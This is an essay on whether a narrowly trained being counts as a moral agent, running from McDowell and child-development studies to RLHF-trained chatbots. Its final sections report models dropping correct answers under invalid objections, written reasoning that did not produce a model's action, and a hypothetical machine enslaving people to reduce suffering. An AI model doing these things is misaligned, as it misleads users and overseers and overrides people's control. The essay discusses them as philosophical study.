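McDowell gives a reason to think that a teacher could not replace the enormous table with a short list of cues, such as blood, tears and raised voices. He describes a kind person as someone who is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires, and who acts because it requires kindness. A lioness defending her cubs does not act for a reason of this sort, so we call her courageous only in a loose sense. He thinks nobody could capture what a kind person knows in a set of rules, because however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would eventually seem wrong even to their author.

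Kind acts are hard to list because they seem to have little in common except that they are kind. Bringing soup to a sick friend is kind, unless he is fasting before an operation. Laughing at someone's mistake is usually unkind, but a nervous new colleague may be relieved when everybody laughs.

Philosophers call such concepts "shapeless" in non-evaluative terms. The debate is mostly about thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which both describe and evaluate. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that some non-cognitivists think we can separate the description from the evaluation, so someone who saw nothing bad in cruelty could still learn which acts are cruel. McDowell denies this because he thinks such a person would not know how to apply the concept to new cases. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick*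 that anyone who, like McDowell, takes thick concepts to be irreducible must accept shapelessness, and with it a radical form of particularism, roughly the view that moral judgement does not rest on general principles.

McDowell's argument rules out a list of cues that would teach someone without the concept of kindness to classify further acts. The complete table is therefore not a counterexample, even though it is finite and would sort every possible act correctly into kind and unkind. Only people who already had the concept could fill it in. A reader without the concept would see a vast number of unrelated entries, and if one were missing, she could not supply it.

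Step 3 requires a much weaker claim than this. A utilitarian may reject shapelessness because he thinks wrong acts have something in common, namely that they produce less happiness than something else the agent could have done. He would still agree that the color red has nothing to do with what makes an act wrong.

McDowell's remarks on teaching are more useful here than his claim about rules. When we teach a child to be kind, we show her what to do in a few cases and explain why that is the thing to do. She can then handle new cases without further advice. McDowell calls this a remarkable fact, and thinks it depends on the human nature and ways of life that pupils share with their teachers. The red-button child's teachers left out the explanation. Since a few lessons of the right kind are enough for an ordinary child, the lack of explanation did more harm than the small number of buttons.

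Human beings are not very good at this either. Many adults notice suffering mainly when they can see a victim's face, and send money for one photographed child but not for a thousand who aren't pictured. Some would do only moderately well if the cue changed but the suffering stayed the same. In *Moral Incompetence*, Morton argues that moral philosophers encourage a naive picture of the virtuous agent, which hides how much harm sincere, intelligent and morally committed people do. In his view, such people are still moral agents, though deeply flawed ones.

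The reply succeeds against anyone who would make McDowell's standard the minimum requirement for moral agency. McDowell is describing full virtue, and he thinks nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing them all, so hardly anyone would qualify as a moral agent by that standard.

The fact that moral competence can be patchy does not help the red-button child, because a person with patchy competence still has some, and she has none. A shopkeeper, for example, may be scrupulous with his customers but cheat his brother over their mother's will. His sister can ask whether he would treat a customer like that, and he may be ashamed, since he already knows what cheating is. McDowell observes that a skilful description of a case can sometimes bring a person to see it in a new light. But a relative who wanted to explain to the red-button child why she should not push her brother would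 have no earlier moral lesson to start from.

### How much responsiveness is enough

Gudmunsen proposes that moral agents must respond "adequately" to moral reasons. They need not be able to respond to every moral reason, but they must respond to them as a general class, so an agent that could respond to only one reason, or very few, would fall short. He suggests typical human beings as the standard for adequacy, so an agent that performs roughly as well as they do would qualify.

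Gudmunsen sets the bar at human performance because it is the lowest bar that nobody disputes, but he does not claim that it is the minimum. Some writers on animal minds set the bar lower, and he reads Floridi and Sanders as setting it at a few reasons or even one. He says ordinary adults are the prototype of a moral agent, and that setting them aside before agreeing on a definition would be as unwise as throwing out the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram before agreeing on what a kilogram was.

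This is sensible, but it makes the measure better at including beings than at excluding them. We have good reason to call a being's responsiveness adequate if it matches that of typical humans, but we can't conclude that it is inadequate if it is somewhat worse, because the true minimum may be lower. "Typical" must also be read loosely, because a strict reading would exclude many people for being slightly worse than their neighbours.

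A further drawback of judging by performance alone is that the child with the complete table would count as a moral agent. She performs at least as well as any human being, yet she only looks up other people's judgements. Gudmunsen can exclude her, but only through his second condition, that a moral agent must be able to be responsible for what it does. He denies that artificial systems which rely on moral deference meet this condition.

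Gudmunsen's own example of an unspeaking person raises the same worry. She cannot put any reason into words, even in her own thoughts, and she acts either from sympathy or by refined mimicry of other people. Gudmunsen thinks she may successfully respond to moral reasons either way. This is plausible for sympathy, which responds to the other person's distress, but doubtful for mimicry. If she were mimicking others and everyone around her began to ignore a man crying for help, she would ignore him too, even though his distress had not changed.

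If typical humans also turned out to work from stored answers, the measure would have a serious problem. Block considers the corresponding question about intelligence and is not sure what he would say. He might have to grant that his machine is intelligent, if "intelligent" refers to whatever goes on in human heads. He compares this to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. There is no evidence that humans work from stored answers, so the possibility gives us no reason to change the verdict on the child.

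The hardest case for the adequacy condition is a child who truly responds to one moral reason and no others. Suppose she cares about injuries. She avoids the button because pressing it would hurt someone, and for the same reason she warns her grandfather about the icy step and won't let her brother play with the kettle. She passes every swapping test that concerns injuries. But promises, lies, theft and unfairness mean nothing to her, and nobody can explain to her why they matter.

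Her lessons were narrow in a different way from the red-button child's. Injuries come in countless forms, and she needs a good deal of general understanding to recognise that ice, kettles and wires can cause them. Fischer and Ravizza would doubt that she could exist, because they think anyone who can respond to one such reason can respond to others. McDowell's argument about the unity of virtue suggests another difficulty. She would try to stop a dentist from pulling a rotten tooth, and if she learned that pulling it would mean less pain in the end, she would still not see why the patient's refusal should count. So she would often do the wrong thing even in cases involving injury.

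She seems answerable for at least some of what she does. If she scalds her brother in a temper, knowing how much it hurts, it is reasonable to blame her as we would other children her age. But it is unfair to blame her for breaking a promise, because she cannot understand what she has done wrong.

Under the fairness argument for step 2, the one-reason child is excused from keeping promises but not from the duty to avoid scalding people, so the argument supports treating her as a moral agent only about injuries. According to both Gudmunsen and step 2, she is not a moral agent at all, and justifying that requires a reason besides fairness. The best one is probably practical. Most real situations involve several kinds of reason, and we call someone a moral agent partly to indicate that we can treat her as morally competent without first checking which reasons she understands.

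The red-button child responds to no moral reasons, so she is not a moral agent even if responding to a single moral reason is enough to be one.

### Being moved by general reasoning

The post *free agents* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, sets a different standard. According to the post, an agent that perfectly followed the rule "Do not harm any human" would still be acting on its designer's understanding of good and bad. The post describes a design for an agent that could develop its own understanding. The agent starts with values its designer chose, learns to reason because reasoning is useful for many tasks, and eventually uses the same skill to revise its values.

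In a fuller version of this view, such an agent begins as what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a wanton, a being that acts on its strongest desire and does not care which desire that is. Frankfurt counts very young children as wantons. The agent later notices that it could act differently, asks what is worth doing, and comes to prefer acting on its best answer. It is then moved mainly by general reasoning, meaning that without the reasoning it would have done something else.

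The red-button child fits the description of a wanton well, since her aversion always determines what she does and she has no opinion about whether it should. Unlike Gudmunsen's measure, the view also offers an explanation of breadth. On this view, people can deal with a new case because the reasoning they learned on old problems applies to any subject.

But an agent can reason well without caring about morality. A commenter on *free agents* raises the case of sociopaths, and recalls stories of attempts to teach them concern for other people. The sociopaths came to understand ordinary values better and used that knowledge to manipulate people. Defenders of the view assume that agents who know enough and reason for long enough will agree that reducing suffering is among the things most worth doing. Without that assumption, agents who reason well might reach any conclusion about what is worth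 doing.

The objection is more relevant to whether reasoners will be good than to whether they will be moral agents. A sociopath's moral agency still depends on whether he recognises his victim's pain as a reason or has only learned to predict what other people will mind.

A moral agent also probably does not have to be moved mainly by reasoning. Huckleberry Finn explicitly reasoned that he should turn Jim in, and he did better by not acting on that reasoning. Someone who helps from sympathy and has never asked what is worth doing may respond to a wide range of moral reasons and still be close to a wanton in Frankfurt's sense.

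Suppose the red-button child became an excellent reasoner but learned nothing about injuries. She would be much better at avoiding red. She might plan her route through the house to stay away from the button, persuade her parents to cover it, and work out which of her friends' houses were likely to have one. But she might also ask herself why she minds red, find no good reason, and decide to get over it. Her aversion would then no longer keep her from pressing the button.

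## The objection that every moral agent was trained

Most children learn their first rules much as the red-button child did. A one-year-old reaches for an electric socket, her father says "no" and moves her hand, and after a few weeks she stops reaching. She hears the same "no" when she pulls the cat's tail. Nobody explains electricity or what cats feel, because she couldn't follow the explanation. If such training disqualifies the red-button child from moral agency, it seems to disqualify everybody, including the adults who trained her.

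An objector can say that the reasons parents later explain to their children are only more training. A mother is pleased when her three-year-old daughter says "it hurts him", but not when she says "I don't care". After enough of this, the thought of hurting someone makes the girl hold back, just as the sight of red makes the red-button child hold back. The objector sees both as conditioned responses, and asks why the first counts as recognising a reason and the second only as an aversion. The girl will never choose her values from scratch, since she could only choose by values she already had. So either a trained response can be enough for moral agency, or there are no moral agents.

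### From drill to understanding

The red-button argument is consistent with everyone starting with training. Step 3 is about what one narrow lesson produced, so other lessons could still produce more. A parrot can be drilled to squawk "fifty-six" whenever it hears "seven eights", and a girl can learn her times tables by chanting them. But only the girl can also work out how many eggs there are in seven boxes of eight. We credit her with arithmetic because she can do this now, even though she too learned by drill.

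The two conditioned responses differ in the same way. Even if the three-year-old learned from approval to mind other people's pain, she minds what makes pressing the button wrong, and she can apply that concern to the cat or a hot kettle. An aversion to red is no help with either. The response to pain does have a causal history, as the objector says, but so does the girl's belief that seven eights are fifty-six.

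This reply assumes that drill can turn into understanding. Aristotle thought it could, and Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, explains how. In Aristotle's terms, someone has "the that" if she knows that a particular act is noble or just, and "the because" if she also understands why. Aristotle quotes Hesiod, who says that the best man knows everything himself, a good man accepts sound advice, and a useless man does neither. On Burnyeat's reading, a well-brought-up young person is like the man who accepts advice. The red-button child has not got even that far, because nobody has advised her about what is right.

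Burnyeat thinks that practice can give a learner "the that" because it teaches her what to enjoy. Suppose a boy's parents make him share his strawberries. At first he protests, but after a while he notices his sister's delight and begins to enjoy sharing. When he now says he has learned that sharing is just, he can mean something that a boy who has only been told so cannot. He still doesn't know why sharing is just, so he isn't yet virtuous, but he has a starting point for learning. Aristotle treats pleasure as a sign of character, and he calls a man temperate if he gives up a bodily pleasure gladly and self-indulgent if he resents giving it up.

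The button lesson could hardly work like this. Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, points out that virtuous action takes different forms in different situations, so practising it means repeatedly doing the right thing rather than the same thing. The red-button child has only ever done the same thing. She also cannot discover the point of doing it. The boy can see his sister's face, but when the child walks past the button, the only good result is that a man in another room stays unhurt, so all she can enjoy is the treat. Many ordinary prohibitions have this drawback, which is one reason parents have to explain them.

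Scholars disagree about how much drill contributes to moral development. Aristotle places habituation in a part of the soul that does not reason, and some interpreters conclude that it teaches a love of honour and a fear of shame but no moral knowledge. Smith (1988) sets out Burnyeat's contrary view that the student of ethics must start with a certain sort of knowledge, not just habits that happen to accord with right reason. Curzer adds that, for Aristotle, people learn why an act is virtuous through teaching. He also opens his article with Aristotle's remarks that punishment is a kind of cure and that the young should be prone to shame, which allow scolding a larger role than Burnyeat's emphasis on pleasure does. But both sides can accept that someone who begins with drill may later gain understanding.

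### What young children already know

The objector also assumes that ordinary children begin with bare prohibitions, and psychologists have tested this. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated the early study of moral development, would largely have agreed with her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kohlberg believed that children between about two and a half and six understand wrong behaviour as little more than what people usually punish.

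Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel suspected that children understand more than Kohlberg thought. From the 1970s, he and colleagues such as Judith Smetana told children short stories about familiar misdeeds, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. The researchers asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had no rule against it or if it happened in another school or country, and why. Children typically said that hitting would be wrong even without a rule, because it hurts, but that pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed them. Most children drew this distinction by their fourth birthday, and Smetana found it in three-year-olds in a 1981 study.

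These children sometimes apply their judgements to the adults who train them. Railton (2020) reports in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures question an authority's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, and give the harm or unfairness as their reason. Children in their second year will try to help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or reward. Railton thinks some of this ability grows out of the infant's need to predict other people. To predict them well, she has to represent what they want and believe, even where it differs from her own wants and beliefs, and she can later use the same representation to see how her actions affect them. If he is right, ordinary children learn a good deal about harm before anyone teaches them a rule about it.

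The evidence from Turiel's questions is weaker than it first looked. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) noticed in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that the harmful acts in these studies were nearly always playground misdeeds, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. They put a wider range of cases to 1,635 adults online. Each participant read about one act in two versions and said whether it was OK. In six sets of stories, an authority had prohibited the act in one version but not in the other.

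| Act | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many adults, then, think that how wrong it is to harm someone depends partly on what the authorities say. They may have a moral reason for this, since a soldier who joins a unit that openly uses rough interrogations in training has in some sense accepted the bruises. Kelly and colleagues did not ask participants to explain their answers, so we cannot tell from the figures how many people reasoned this way. The order in which people read the two versions also affected the results in all but three of the scenarios, and the researchers were unsure how to interpret this.

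The survey makes it unwise to use Turiel's questions as a test of moral agency, since half the adults in the hitting study might fail. It does not show that four-year-olds are mistaken about hitting or only pretend to care about it. Children's answers also depend on more than the act itself. In Nobes and Pawson's *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, 129 children aged four to nine thought it less acceptable for a child to break or change a rule than for an adult.

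The red-button child would even appear to be making a moral judgement in her answers to some of Turiel's questions. If her father said there was no longer a rule about the button, she would still want nothing to do with it, in this house or any other. Her aversion would therefore look independent of authority and general in scope, which are supposed to be signs of a moral judgement. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues cite Shaun Nichols's finding that American children treat disgusting breaches of table manners as serious and as wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say. But the red-button child could not explain why she should leave the button alone, whereas an ordinary four-year-old who knew about the wire could.

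### Accidents and attempts

Children's grasp of wrongness also changes after the age of four. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, tested 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard two stories. In one pair, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, and another aims at the mirror but the ball lands in the box. The researchers asked whether each boy was naughty and deserved punishment.

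Between the ages of four and eight, the share of children who condemned the accident fell by about 40 percentage points. The share who condemned the failed attempt rose by about 20 points, but only because of children who heard that story second. Among those who heard it first, about 70% condemned the attempt at every age. Across all ages, children's first answers showed that they treated naughtiness and punishment as different questions. For accidents, 34% called the boy naughty but 53% wanted him punished, whereas for attempts, 77% called him naughty and 56% wanted him punished.

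Cushman and colleagues think that children first come to judge wrongness by intentions, and that this judgment then restrains their wish to punish. Children who had just said whether the accidental mirror-breaker was naughty were less likely to want him punished (30%) than children who answered the punishment question first (52%). Answering the punishment question first made almost no difference to whether children called him naughty. The researchers conclude that moral concepts themselves change in these years, because better mind-reading or self-control would presumably have affected both questions equally. That is plausible, but each child took part only once, so the study did not follow any child's ideas over time. The researchers also discarded 28% of the four-year-olds' responses because the children had misunderstood the story.

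One suggestion from Cushman and colleagues helps the objector. To explain why even four-year-olds condemn failed attempts, they tentatively propose that small children react automatically to "bad acts". On the simpler version of this idea, a familiar type of action, such as lunging at someone with outstretched hands, triggers the reaction, and the child needs no general idea of an intention to harm. She would then be a little like the red-button child, except that she responds to pushing instead of red. Adults seem to keep some of these reactions. They show physical signs of aversion when they have to hit a plastic baby doll against a table, even though this hurts nobody.

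But four-year-olds cannot be relying only on such reactions. They condemned accidental harm less often (59%) than a separate group condemned deliberate harm (90%), so they were already giving some weight to what the boy meant to do. An ordinary child of that age has trained habits, quick aversions and real but patchy understanding. She notices when someone is hurt, treats the hurt as a reason against whatever caused it, and can sometimes say so to an adult who has made a bad rule. The red-button child has the habits and aversions but not the understanding.

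### Capacity and potential

The red-button child could presumably acquire that understanding, since nothing in the case suggests she is slow to learn. This potential may seem to make her a moral agent already.

A fluent French speaker sitting in silence has a capacity she isn't using, while someone who has never studied French has only the potential to acquire it. If a lost tourist needs an interpreter, only the first can help. Similarly, the wily man who ignores every moral reason has the capacity that Step 2 requires but refuses to use it, while the red-button child has only the potential to acquire it.

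Her potential still gives the adults a reason to explain things to her, a reason they would not have with a goldfish. But blaming her today would be as unfair as being annoyed with the second passenger for not interpreting.

The line between having a capacity and having only the potential for it is sometimes hard to draw. If a child would see why she should leave the button alone after hearing one sentence about the wire, she already has the capacity and lacks only information. If she would first need two years of living with other people, she has only the potential. A child who would need a long afternoon of questions falls somewhere in between.

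### Whether the past matters in itself

So far, the reply to the objection has judged beings by what they can do now, regardless of how they gained the ability. This implies that a being with no past could be a moral agent in its first second of existence. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, discusses such imaginary beings, which philosophers call instant agents. One of them, Athena, comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and the ability to shed any of them. In another story, scientists grow a human body, keep it unconscious for years and then give it a copy of a normal adult's psychology, including false memories. It will live for a minute at most and has to make a moral decision at once.

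Mele does not say whether the being in the second story is responsible for its decision, and he isn't sure that Athena is possible. On Donald Davidson's view of the mind, she would have no thoughts, because nothing in her past would connect them to the world. But Mele argues that if she is possible, nobody needs a history of earlier actions to be responsible for an action now.

Mele does think history can matter in another way. Suppose a kind woman has worked for years on her character, and manipulators replace her values overnight with those of a ruthless killer. The next morning she acts on them without hesitation. Harry Frankfurt held that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what she does, and her attitudes fit together well enough, it makes no difference how she came to have them. Mele finds it hard to believe that this woman is responsible. He concludes that responsibility requires that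 no one has suddenly erased long-standing values the agent was responsible for and installed opposite ones without her consent.

Ordinary upbringing does not fit that description, because a toddler has no long-standing values for her parents to erase. Mele's view therefore gives the objector no reason to think that training disqualifies everybody. He also rejects a principle the objector might rely on, that a person is responsible for an act only if she is responsible for some part of the inner condition that led to it. Newborn babies are responsible for nothing, so if any of them grow up to be responsible for something, the principle is false. A sceptic who denies that anyone is ever responsible can keep the principle, but she then objects to all praise and blame, and the red-button child is no special problem for her.

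Mele allows that a weaker principle may be true, namely that someone who is not at all responsible for her inner condition cannot be fully responsible for what she does. This fits the fact that the first acts we give children any credit for are small ones, such as helping a playmate find his shoes. He also accepts that there may be a period before these acts when it is unclear whether a child is responsible.

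A child's first morally responsible acts are the hardest test of whether history matters to responsibility. Mickey, a nice little boy, is kind to a playmate, and this may be the first thing he has ever been responsible for. Mike is a rascal who would have been unkind, but manipulators gave him values like Mickey's while he slept, so he is kind too. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible for his good behaviour. Michael McKenna replies that neither boy had any control over the values he started with, so both have them by luck, and the source of the luck cannot matter. Mele answers that if the manipulators gave Mickey a rascal's values instead, it would seem unfair to blame him for being nasty the next morning. Although Mickey was not yet morally responsible for anything, he had learned from the results of his actions, and so had helped a little to form the values he lost.

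Suppose the manipulators give the red-button child an ordinary child's understanding of other people's pain and tell her about the wire. In the morning she leaves the button alone because pressing it would hurt someone. She now meets step 2, so by the red-button argument she is a moral agent, even though she did nothing to become one. Mele might still deny her credit for leaving the button alone, because she had no chance of acting for this reason without the manipulators. An agent's past could therefore affect what she deserves for a particular act without affecting whether she is a moral agent.

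### Natural selection as the trainer

An objector can extend the argument from parents to natural selection. Human beings tend to care for their children, return favours and resent cheats, in good part because ancestors with these tendencies left more descendants. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that this evolutionary influence is a serious problem for moral realism, by which she means the view that some things are good or right independently of what anybody values.

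Street offers the realist two options. The first is to say that the independent moral truth had no influence on how selection shaped our values. It would then be an astonishing coincidence if our values matched that truth. The second is to say that our ancestors did better because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks biology has a simpler explanation. Parents who looked after their children had more surviving children, and this would have been true whether or not parents really ought to look after their children.

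On the first option, humanity seems worse off than the trained child. The adults who trained her at least knew about the injury, whereas natural selection involves no knowledge. If our values match the moral truth, we seem more like the child who happens to dislike red.

David Enoch defends realism by proposing a connection between our values and the moral truth in which neither causes the other. He suggests that survival, or whatever else selection favours, is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive. If survival is good, many of their resulting judgements will be roughly true, even though nobody detected any moral truths. Similarly, two clocks set by the same person can agree without affecting each other.

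Critics reply that Enoch defends our moral claims by assuming one of them, that survival is good. This is true, but it may not be a decisive objection, since nobody can check the reliability of eyesight without looking at something. Railton similarly points out that infants have to place some trust in their senses and memory before they can gather any evidence about whether to trust them. A harder problem is that selection might have favoured something worthless. Enoch admits that some luck was involved in its favouring something good, though much less than if each of our moral beliefs had matched the truth separately.

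Constructivists avoid the coincidence by holding that moral truths depend in some way on the values or practical reasoning of beings like us. If selection helped form those values, it isn't surprising that they fit the moral truths. Street prefers a view of this kind. Its main problem is that a perfectly consistent being with horrible values might have no reason to change them. If all the red-button child cared about was staying away from red, for example, she might have no reason of her own to spare the man in the next room. Kantian constructivists try to avoid this result by arguing that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to valuing other people.

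None of this undermines step 1, which is a claim about the child's own reasons. When a woman keeps her hand off the button because a man would be hurt, the injury is her reason, even if evolution explains why she minds other people's injuries. Similarly, the price of eggs can be a shopper's reason for buying them, although evolution explains why he gets hungry. The trainer's-design objection failed because the adults' good intentions could not make the injury one of the child's reasons. The lack of any intention behind natural selection is likewise irrelevant to whether the injury is one of the woman's reasons.

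Street's argument instead concerns the red-button case's assumption that there are correct moral rules for the child to keep. A realist has to explain how people could know what those rules are, whether by Enoch's account or another. A constructivist can accept that there are such rules but understand their correctness differently, and the four steps still hold. The four-step argument would fail only if Street's challenge led to the conclusion that no moral rule is correct, because then no one, including the child, would be conforming to correct rules, by accident or otherwise.

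## What the argument implies for trained AI systems

Companies train AI chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, much as the adults gave the red-button child a treat for walking past the button. Suppose such a chatbot refuses to help a man track down his former wife. We might ask whether it is a moral agent, and also whether it will keep behaving well in situations that nobody prepared it for. The red-button argument is about moral agency, but much of the worry about AI is about future behaviour.

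Moral agency and reliable good behavior are separate. The red-button child lacks both because she responds only to red, but the child with the complete table behaves well everywhere without being a moral agent, and the wily man is a moral agent who behaves badly. So even if no present AI system is a moral agent, we still have to find out how far we can rely on each one.

### What a chatbot learns from approval

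A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. The text includes racial slurs and instructions for making bombs, so developers train the model further before they release it. Semler describes a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to the same prompt, for instance by accuracy or harmfulness. Developers use the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rank a new answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well.

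Semler thinks that a chatbot trained in this way acts, at best, in accordance with moral reasons. She allows for the sake of argument that it may act for reasons of some kind, if a reason is just a fact that favours an action given the system's goals. But those reasons would concern what people prefer, and people's preferences match morality only contingently. If the raters had liked sexist answers, the chatbot would have given them. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He has a reason to keep quiet, but not a moral one, and she thinks none of ChatGPT's reasons are moral either.

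Semler allows that machines can pick up some of what matters morally. A robot vacuum cleaner steers around people, but in the same way it steers around chair legs. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned to balance three duties, but someone had to tell it how strongly each duty applied. Chatbots do better, because they often recognise a harmful request without being told to look for one. But in her view, the moral importance of the harm is still not why they recognise it.

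Her point that different raters would have produced a different chatbot doesn't show what the actual chatbot responds to. An ordinary girl who minds other people's pain is responding to that pain, even if she might have grown up cruel with parents who applauded cruelty. To find out what the chatbot responds to, we have to leave its training as it was and change the facts of the case, as in the test that swaps a button's colour and its effect. The reward model is also used mainly during training, so whether the finished chatbot resembles the man with the joke or responds to the harm itself depends on what it learned.

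Semler replies that children also start with praise and scolding but later learn to reflect on moral principles. She doubts that a system trained on patterns and rankings can acquire this ability. Her doubt is about what such systems can learn, so evidence could overturn it.

### Memorised answers

Some early evidence made language models look good at moral reasoning. Tanmay and colleagues (2023), whose study Semler discusses, gave several models the Defining Issues Test, which draws on Kohlberg's theory of moral development. The test-taker reads a dilemma, says what should be done, rates a list of considerations and picks the four most important. GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students.

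Kohlberg's theory is so popular that the models' training data probably included examples of the answers it ranks highest. The researchers wrote new dilemmas to get around this, but Semler points out that these resembled familiar ones in structure. She adds that a model can give a good reason that had no influence on its verdict. In another experiment she cites, models answered difficult questions correctly but often changed their answers when the user raised an invalid objection, which someone who understood why her answer was right would not do so easily.

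Semler's evidence ends in 2024, so it is an unreliable guide to later systems. *Artificial Persons*, written in 2026, credits the leading models with considerable normative competence. They can identify what matters morally in new cases, and changes in wording affect their judgements less than they affect those of typical human subjects. But the paper does not conclude that any current system has the sense of justice Rawls requires of citizens.

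The same paper mentions a result by Kilov and colleagues (2025) that is more informative than an overall score. The models' moral reasoning was rated at or above the human level when the morally important features of a case were clear, but below it when they were not. Test dilemmas usually leave out irrelevant details, which removes much of the work of identifying what matters. A model might weigh reasons well once somebody has listed them, and still overlook the one sentence about a sick child in forty pages of emails about a late delivery.

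Researchers can also look for reasons inside a model, which no parent can do with a child. They can alter the internal activity that corresponds to one premise and see whether the conclusion changes. If a model says it refused a request because someone would get hurt, this test could help show whether the thought of the injury affected the refusal. The model's own account is not enough, because *Artificial Persons* cites experiments in which the reasoning a model wrote out did not produce its action. These methods are still at an early stage.

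### Reliability and the right reasons

*Artificial Persons* considers the role of Rawls's requirement that citizens act from principles of justice. Rawls wanted to exclude people who keep fair terms only while it suits them. For example, a minority party might defend free speech while it is weak and abolish it after winning an election. According to the paper, the problem is that such people's compliance is fragile. A being acts from the principles if it is disposed to keep to them across the full range of political circumstances, including when it would gain by breaking them.

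None of this requires feelings, so the paper supports Semler's side in the dispute over consciousness. It suggests that a machine could get the necessary steadiness from its training, from a document setting out its principles, or from a program that checks its proposed actions and blocks the forbidden ones. Researchers could test the steadiness directly, for example by putting a system in the majority in a simulated vote, then in the minority, and checking whether the procedure it calls fair changes.

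But steadiness is not enough if Arpaly is right about the perfectly reliable shopkeeper who cares only about profit. If the rest of the system keeps proposing to cheat people, the program that blocks forbidden actions merely prevents the cheating, as the guild's inspectors did with the shopkeeper. One could reply that the program is part of the system, as a person's conscience is part of her. This reply is more convincing if the checks also affect which actions the system proposes, because a person who had to stop herself from robbing every customer would have a weak conscience.

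*Artificial Persons* can answer the doubt about the shopkeeper, because it also requires the system to understand the principles and apply them to particular cases. It adds that examining the system's internals might show whether the principles motivate it. With these conditions, steadiness is evidence of the right kind of response, not a substitute for it. Rawls was asking who should count as an equal citizen, and a liberal state has good reason not to pry into people's motives. But philosophers who want to know whether someone deserves credit for an honest act have to ask about her motives.

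According to the paper, the type of neural network in today's language models probably could never have a sense of justice by itself, and such a capacity, if it comes at all, will probably come from deliberate design. It would also have to last, because Rawls attributes a sense of justice to a person over a complete life. A single run of a chatbot may end within minutes.

Railton is more hopeful that ordinary learning could produce ethical sensitivity, by which he means a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. If engineers added this capacity to a finished machine, someone could presumably remove it without making the machine less intelligent. Railton suggests that it might instead grow with the machine's general intelligence. Infants work out much of the structure of their language from what they overhear, and programs can learn grammar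 and meaning from large amounts of text in a somewhat similar way. Programs might also learn what matters ethically this way, from records of how people treat one another.

He finds some support in studies of psychopaths, who tend to have poor attention and impulse control, and to misjudge what will be bad for themselves as well as others. He also thinks that cooperation makes a community better at learning. Self-driving cars that shared their data would learn more about driving safely than cars that each used their data for their own advantage.

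This argument has a gap, because an agent can understand people without caring about them. A blackmailer, for example, needs a very accurate idea of what his victim fears. Railton recognises this, since he says that an artificial system would also have to give other people's goals weight of their own when it decides what to do. He concedes that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but replies that they exploit communities of trust that they could not have built. That may be a good reason to expect a society of intelligent machines to cooperate, but it is less reassuring about a single machine, which could exploit our trust as the blackmailer does.

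### Handing over a decision

If present systems are not moral agents, it may be wrong to let them make certain decisions, however well they make them. Semler argues for this with the case of Camilla, an executive who must dismiss one of two employees. There is a right answer, but finding it would take time that Camilla doesn't have, and her company allows her to delegate. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. Semler stipulates that the assistant and the AI system would both choose the person Camilla would have chosen, and could give good reasons for the choice.

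The coin is clearly a bad way to decide. Semler thinks using the AI system is also wrong, because dismissing someone should be a moral action and the system can produce only behaviour. Suppose Fabiana loses her job and believes the choice was a mistake. If the assistant manager chose her, she can ask whether he wronged her. An AI system can harm her but cannot wrong her, just as a gust of wind can knock a man over without wronging him. The man could demand an apology from an angry passer-by who pushed him, but not from the wind.

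Semler argues that a right is of little use if nobody can violate or respect it, even though it may seem better for Fabiana if nobody has wronged her. She compares this situation to one in which we never make promises for fear of breaking them. We would wrong fewer people, but nobody would benefit from our promises.

A more serious objection is that Camilla wrongs Fabiana by using the system. Semler replies that Fabiana's complaint is that she was the wrong person to dismiss, while all she could blame Camilla for is letting a machine choose. But employers often have to answer for decisions based on somebody else's work. If a laboratory mixes up two drug tests and a company fires the wrong driver, the driver can complain to the company about losing his job, not only about its choice of laboratory. Camilla can take the same responsibility for dismissing Fabiana, especially if she reads the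 system's reasons and can reverse its choice. Semler's argument is more persuasive when no human takes this responsibility. She also limits her conclusion to decisions with high moral stakes.

Better machines would not remove every reason for having humans make such decisions. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines artificial systems that respond to moral reasons and act from morality, but have no conscious experience. She argues that it is sometimes justified to prefer a human doctor to an equally competent artificial one, even if both are moral agents. The preference may look like prejudice, but on her account some roles depend on relationships, or on forms of responsibility, that require more than moral agency.

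### Rules without understanding

Whether a system will keep behaving well is a separate question. Arvan is pessimistic about systems that follow moral rules without understanding them as we do. He considers a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it must learn from human behaviour. Some people want others to suffer, so Russell would have the machine ignore such preferences. Arvan asks how the machine should interpret that instruction.

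Programmers could define suffering by its outward signs, such as screaming and weeping, and have the machine disregard any preference for causing them. The machine might then try to free every prisoner, stop the Allied landings in Normandy, and keep parents from sending a crying child to her room. It would respond to tears as the red-button child responds to red. If told to minimise suffering overall, it might conclude that people would suffer less if it enslaved them. Programmers could also build in some flexibility, or let the machine learn how flexible to be, but Arvan thinks none of these methods can reliably prevent inhumane behaviour.

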